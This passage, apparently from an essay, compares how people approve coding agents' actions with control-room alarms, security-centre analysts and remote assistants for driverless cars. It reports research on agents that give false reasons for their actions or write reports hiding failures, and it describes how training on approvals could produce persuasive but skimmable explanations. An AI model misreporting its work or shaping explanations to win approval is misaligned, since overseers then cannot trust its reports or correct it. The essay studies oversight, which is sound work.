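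*Humans Are Dynamic — Our Tools Should Be Too* (Sundaramurthy, Wesch and colleagues, 2017) is the fullest account, covering four years at two academic and three corporate centres. The fieldworkers had expected urgent detective work but found boredom. It opens with "Adam", a composite of several real analysts. He works through about 20 alarms by following the centre's written procedure, and passes anything difficult to a more senior team. When he was new he tried to investigate, but kept hearing that he had "no access". His managers count the alarms he closes each day because the centre has to justify its budget.

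The fieldworkers did not count the attacks that analysts missed, so nobody can say how much harm this did. But the fieldwork casts doubt on the idea that approvers skim prompts mainly because they are untrained and have other work to do. Adam worked in a dedicated room and his job was to judge alarms, yet he had little reason to look closely because he could seldom act on what he found.

One fieldworker spent about ten minutes on each malware alarm, searching 70 gigabytes of daily logs to identify the computer involved and its owner. At 15 alarms a day, this took two and a half hours. The team built a tool that collected the same facts in ten seconds, which gave analysts time for harder investigations. The manager saw how easy the tool was to use and told a compliance analyst with no malware expertise to handle these alarms too, so the team had to redesign the tool for him. Sundaramurthy,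 McHugh and colleagues concluded from such cases that new tools succeed only if they resolve conflicts between what analysts and managers want (*Turning Contradictions into Innovations*, 2016). Companies that hope automated review will free people's attention for important decisions could have the same problem, because managers may fill the free time with more work.

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security centre workers and interviewed 21, from seven centres. The title comes from a lead analyst who said 99 per cent of alarms were false, "but we still have to look at them". One survey respondent found one real threat in every 100 alarms investigated, but another found 50 in every 200.

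In most of these alarms, the software had correctly detected something that resembled an attack, but the activity was legitimate. For example, one customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes a table, and attackers try to slip it into websites, so every sale set off an alarm. The analysts couldn't switch the alarm off because the software couldn't distinguish a sale from a real attack.

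Security analysts need to know what the company sells to dismiss some alarms safely. Analysts in one centre spent time on a surge of unusual traffic that came from a new security tool. Nobody had told them about the tool, and the networking team at the next desks didn't know about it either. Analysts who worked for outside contractors had a harder time because they knew only what the customer chose to share. These findings are good evidence for the prediction that people judge a request by whether it fits the work they can see.

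### Remote assistance for driverless cars

When a driverless car's software can't confidently interpret a situation, such as an unusual road closure, the car sends a request to a person in an office. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they used these remote assistants.

Companies differ in what they let their assistants do. At Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, assistants can only give information or advice, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). May Mobility's assistants can suggest a driving choice or approve a car's proposal to go outside its pre-approved behaviour. This arrangement is close to management by consent, although the car can still reject or delay what the assistant has approved. Tesla's assistants can also drive a car themselves as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour.

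Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). They don't follow particular cars. Whoever is free and qualified gets the request, answers it within seconds, and returns to the pool. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime and can reject the advice. In its reply to Markey, Waymo said the software resolves the vast majority of requests before a person answers.

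How often people intervene is unknown because all seven companies refused to say, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo's staffing gives a rough upper limit. With 70 people on duty at all times, staff work 11,760 hours a week. The cars make about 400,000 paid trips a week, which leaves less than two minutes of staff time per trip. Staff spend part of that time waiting, checking whether cars are clean and dealing with collisions. But an exchange takes only seconds, so they could still handle several per trip.

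Investigators have recorded at least one wrong answer, described in a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. A Waymo car with nobody in it came the other way and stopped, as the law requires. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to an assistant in Michigan, who answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

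There was no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. Its report does not state why the assistant gave that answer, what the assistant could see, or whether an assistant was involved in the other incidents that the Austin school district has reported.

Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025 to update their software. On 9 November 2026, the US road safety regulator began reviewing whether the update had worked, because most of the school bus incidents had occurred after Waymo said the cars had been updated, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

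One wrong answer doesn't show how often assistants err, because the total number of answers is unknown. But the assistant had several advantages over a programmer. The question was short, in plain English and about one visible fact, and answering such questions was the assistant's job. The assistant did not know the history of the scene, though, because Waymo's staff do not follow a car before it sends a request.

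The car had also already taken the right precaution, and a person's answer removed it. Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can itself introduce errors, as it did here. The wording may matter too. The answer that let the car go in Austin was "No", which may make it less obvious than pressing yes that the person is allowing something.

### Seven differences and the five predictions

The table uses short labels for the five predictions. "Clearing prompts" means that approvers will answer prompts to get them out of the way. "Judging by fit" means that they will judge an action by how well it fits the work in view. "Gradual loosening" means that their settings and habits will loosen over time. "Reworking the prompts" means that they will change the prompts, for better or worse. "Missing details" means that they will miss wrong details more often than wrong aims.

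| Difference from control rooms | Prediction it strengthens | Prediction it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt asks for permission | Missing details | Clearing prompts, in part |
| Approvers lack training and colleagues | Clearing prompts, judging by fit, gradual loosening | Reworking the prompts, as regards improvements |
| The approver wants the task finished | Clearing prompts, gradual loosening | None |
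| People can undo many actions | None | Gradual loosening, in part |
| The agent can explain itself | Missing details | Judging by fit, in part |
| Agents change every few months | Gradual loosening | Reworking the prompts, as regards improvements |
| A machine can do much of the checking | None | Clearing prompts, gradual loosening |

#### Permission instead of a warning

If an approver ignores a prompt, the agent waits, which is usually harmless, whereas a fault may get worse if an operator ignores an alarm. An approver can't face an alarm flood in the strict sense unless she runs several agents at once, so the part of the first prediction that depends on the number of prompts is weaker than the accidents at Milford Haven and Longford suggest.

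A control-room alarm means that a reading has crossed a limit, but most approval prompts appear because the action belongs to a class that needs permission, whether or not anything is wrong. Approvers therefore start with less reason for suspicion, which may be why most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

An approval prompt is a request for consent, so the experiments with airline pilots are a closer precedent than the alarm studies. The prediction about missed details came from those experiments, which makes it somewhat safer than if it rested on the alarm studies.

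#### Training and colleagues

Aurora trains its assistants with coursework, shadowing and supervised practice, and tests them before they start. It also limits their use of personal devices at work. Tesla audits a random selection of its assistants' decisions and takes assistants off duty for coaching if they misunderstood something. A programmer with a coding agent usually has none of this, and may be watching YouTube while the agent works.

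Gaube and colleagues think that organisations have to assign oversight as a role and often need to divide it. One person might check single outputs, an expert might review borderline cases, and developers might look for patterns over weeks. A lone approver can check single outputs but perhaps can't do the other two jobs. If she gradually stops reading prompts, nobody else is in a position to notice. The nuclear operators' better workarounds came from skilled people who could see one another's panels, so similar improvements may be rarer among approvers.

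The approver often knows her own project well, while an analyst at an outside contractor may never have seen a plan of the customer's network. This should give her one advantage over the analyst in recognising a request that doesn't fit. The Austin case and the fieldwork on analysts also suggest that training and a dedicated job don't guarantee good checking.

#### Wanting the task finished

Control-room operators have felt pressure to keep production going, as when the staff at Milford Haven kept the cracking unit running, but they hadn't asked for the alarms. A person approving an agent's actions has set the task herself, so each refusal delays something she wants.

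Personal stakes can also make people too cautious. Some of the analysts whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed forwarded many doubtful alarms, because their employer might look incompetent or have to pay a fine if they missed a real attack. A programmer could lose her own work by approving a bad command, so she has a reason to be careful that Anthropic's testers lacked. Still, refusing a command inconveniences her immediately, while approving a bad one harms her only occasionally. That probably pushes most people towards approving, though nobody has measured the effect in approvers.

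#### Actions that people can undo

A programmer can restore a file that an agent damages if she has a copy, whereas a control-room operator can't reverse an explosion. It can therefore make sense for the programmer to read fewer approval prompts. Suppose one action in a thousand would do damage, and reading each prompt takes ten seconds. Even if she catches every damaging action, she spends 2.8 hours reading for each one she stops. She would save time by not reading if she could repair the damage in half an hour, but she should read if she would lose a week's work.

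A programmer who loosens her settings for actions she can reverse may be making a good decision, and the parallel with NASA's O-rings is misleading for those actions. Anthropic classified only 0.8 per cent of a large sample of agent actions as irreversible. If the same share of approval prompts involved irreversible actions, an approver who answered 200 prompts a week would see one or two of them.

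But a general approval setting covers both reversible and irreversible actions. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) lists as one feature of agents that their actions may be difficult or impossible to undo, because they reach other people's systems as well as the user's own. Reversing an action also depends on somebody noticing the damage while a good copy still exists. Many of the losses in the public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected were at least partly permanent.

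#### Explanations

An alarm message is fixed text that an engineer wrote in advance, but an agent can describe what it is about to do, and the approver can ask it why. Security analysts complained that alarms gave too little context and no reasons, and many of them would have welcomed such explanations. An approval prompt therefore need not be as isolated as the second prediction assumes.

An agent's explanation of its action may be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that were not the real basis for their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. Control-room instruments can also mislead, as the display of the stuck valve did at Milford Haven, but that display had not been shaped by what operators found convincing, as an agent's explanation may be.

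An agent's explanations might adapt to the people who approve its actions, because companies often train models on people's reactions. Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could go wrong, though they do not show that it has happened. A tired approver accepts a plan because the explanation reads well. If the company counts her approval as a success and trains the agent on it, the agent learns to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. The next approver then has even less reason to look further.

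Explanations also make details easier to miss. The description of the command reassured the programmer who was deleting her shop's old logs. If she had seen only the command, she would at least have been unsure what it did.

#### Agents that keep changing

The Longford plant had run for 28 years, and an operator there could still use knowledge from decades earlier. A programmer may learn over three months that her agent handles databases well but often misjudges file paths. She may then be given a new model with different weaknesses. Her allow rules stay in the settings file, so they apply to a model she has never checked.

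The new model may well be better, in which case keeping the old rules does no harm. But she can't assume that a particular fault is gone. Waymo, for example, still had to show the regulator that its school bus update worked after announcing it.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people will not simply adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They say that people evaluate a search engine's results but have to authorise an agent's actions across a long task, and that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust. The first reason is more convincing. Rapid change makes it harder to learn how one agent behaves, but some good habits, such as comparing files before and after the agent changes them, work with any agent.

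#### A machine that checks

The last difference weakens the predictions most. If an automated reviewer handles routine actions, people have few prompts to clear and little reason to write broad allow rules. In Anthropic's experiment, the reviewer also stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did.

Control rooms have automatic protection too, but a cut-off on a tank responds to one measured level, while a reviewer has to interpret what a command would do. Security centres are a closer parallel, and staff there have resisted automatic action. Before hackers stole card data from the American retailer Target in 2013, its security software detected their malware. Staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to a team in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The software could have deleted the malware by itself, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues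 say this is common, because security staff distrust the software after its false alarms and a wrong automatic decision could interrupt the business.

When software wrongly blocks a coding agent's action, it does much less harm than a wrong block in a security centre, because the agent usually just tries another way. This is a good reason to expect automated review to last, although automatic responses in security centres did not. Automated review will also leave people with fewer but harder decisions, often when they have been doing something else.

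### Does the comparison mislead?

A critic could accept all this and still argue that studying control rooms adds nothing. People skip checks that almost never matter, and knowing that is enough to predict that approvers will clear prompts and loosen their settings. Worse, the alarm floods drew attention to the number of prompts, but Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands before they had answered many prompts. The critic could add that lessons about how to run an alarm list come too late to be useful, because auto mode is now Claude Code's default and the job of approving prompts is disappearing.

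Some of this is right. The alarm record is a poor guide to how many prompts are too many, and the simple explanation covers clearing and loosening well enough. But it doesn't predict which mistakes people will miss when they do look. The experiments on pilots gave a reason to separate wrong aims from wrong details, though no one has yet tested this properly on approvers. The simple explanation also gives no reason to ask what people do instead of reading prompts. The Canadian nuclear operators' workarounds are a reason to ask, and some approvers do compare files or limit what the agent can reach.

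The claim that the job is disappearing is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues discuss the argument that better-trained agents will make oversight obsolete, and respond that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. Waymo's cars travel over four million miles a week without a driver, but the company still keeps about 70 people on duty to answer questions. Automation has left them with brief, isolated decisions about situations they did not see develop. Auto mode puts users in a similar position when it hands control back after repeated blocks.

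A remote assistance room is probably a better model for that kind of work than a refinery control room. Most of what the public knows about these rooms comes from the companies' own letters, which leave out how often people intervene. An ethnographer who sat beside the assistants for a few months could record what they see when a question arrives, how long they look at it, and what they do when unsure.
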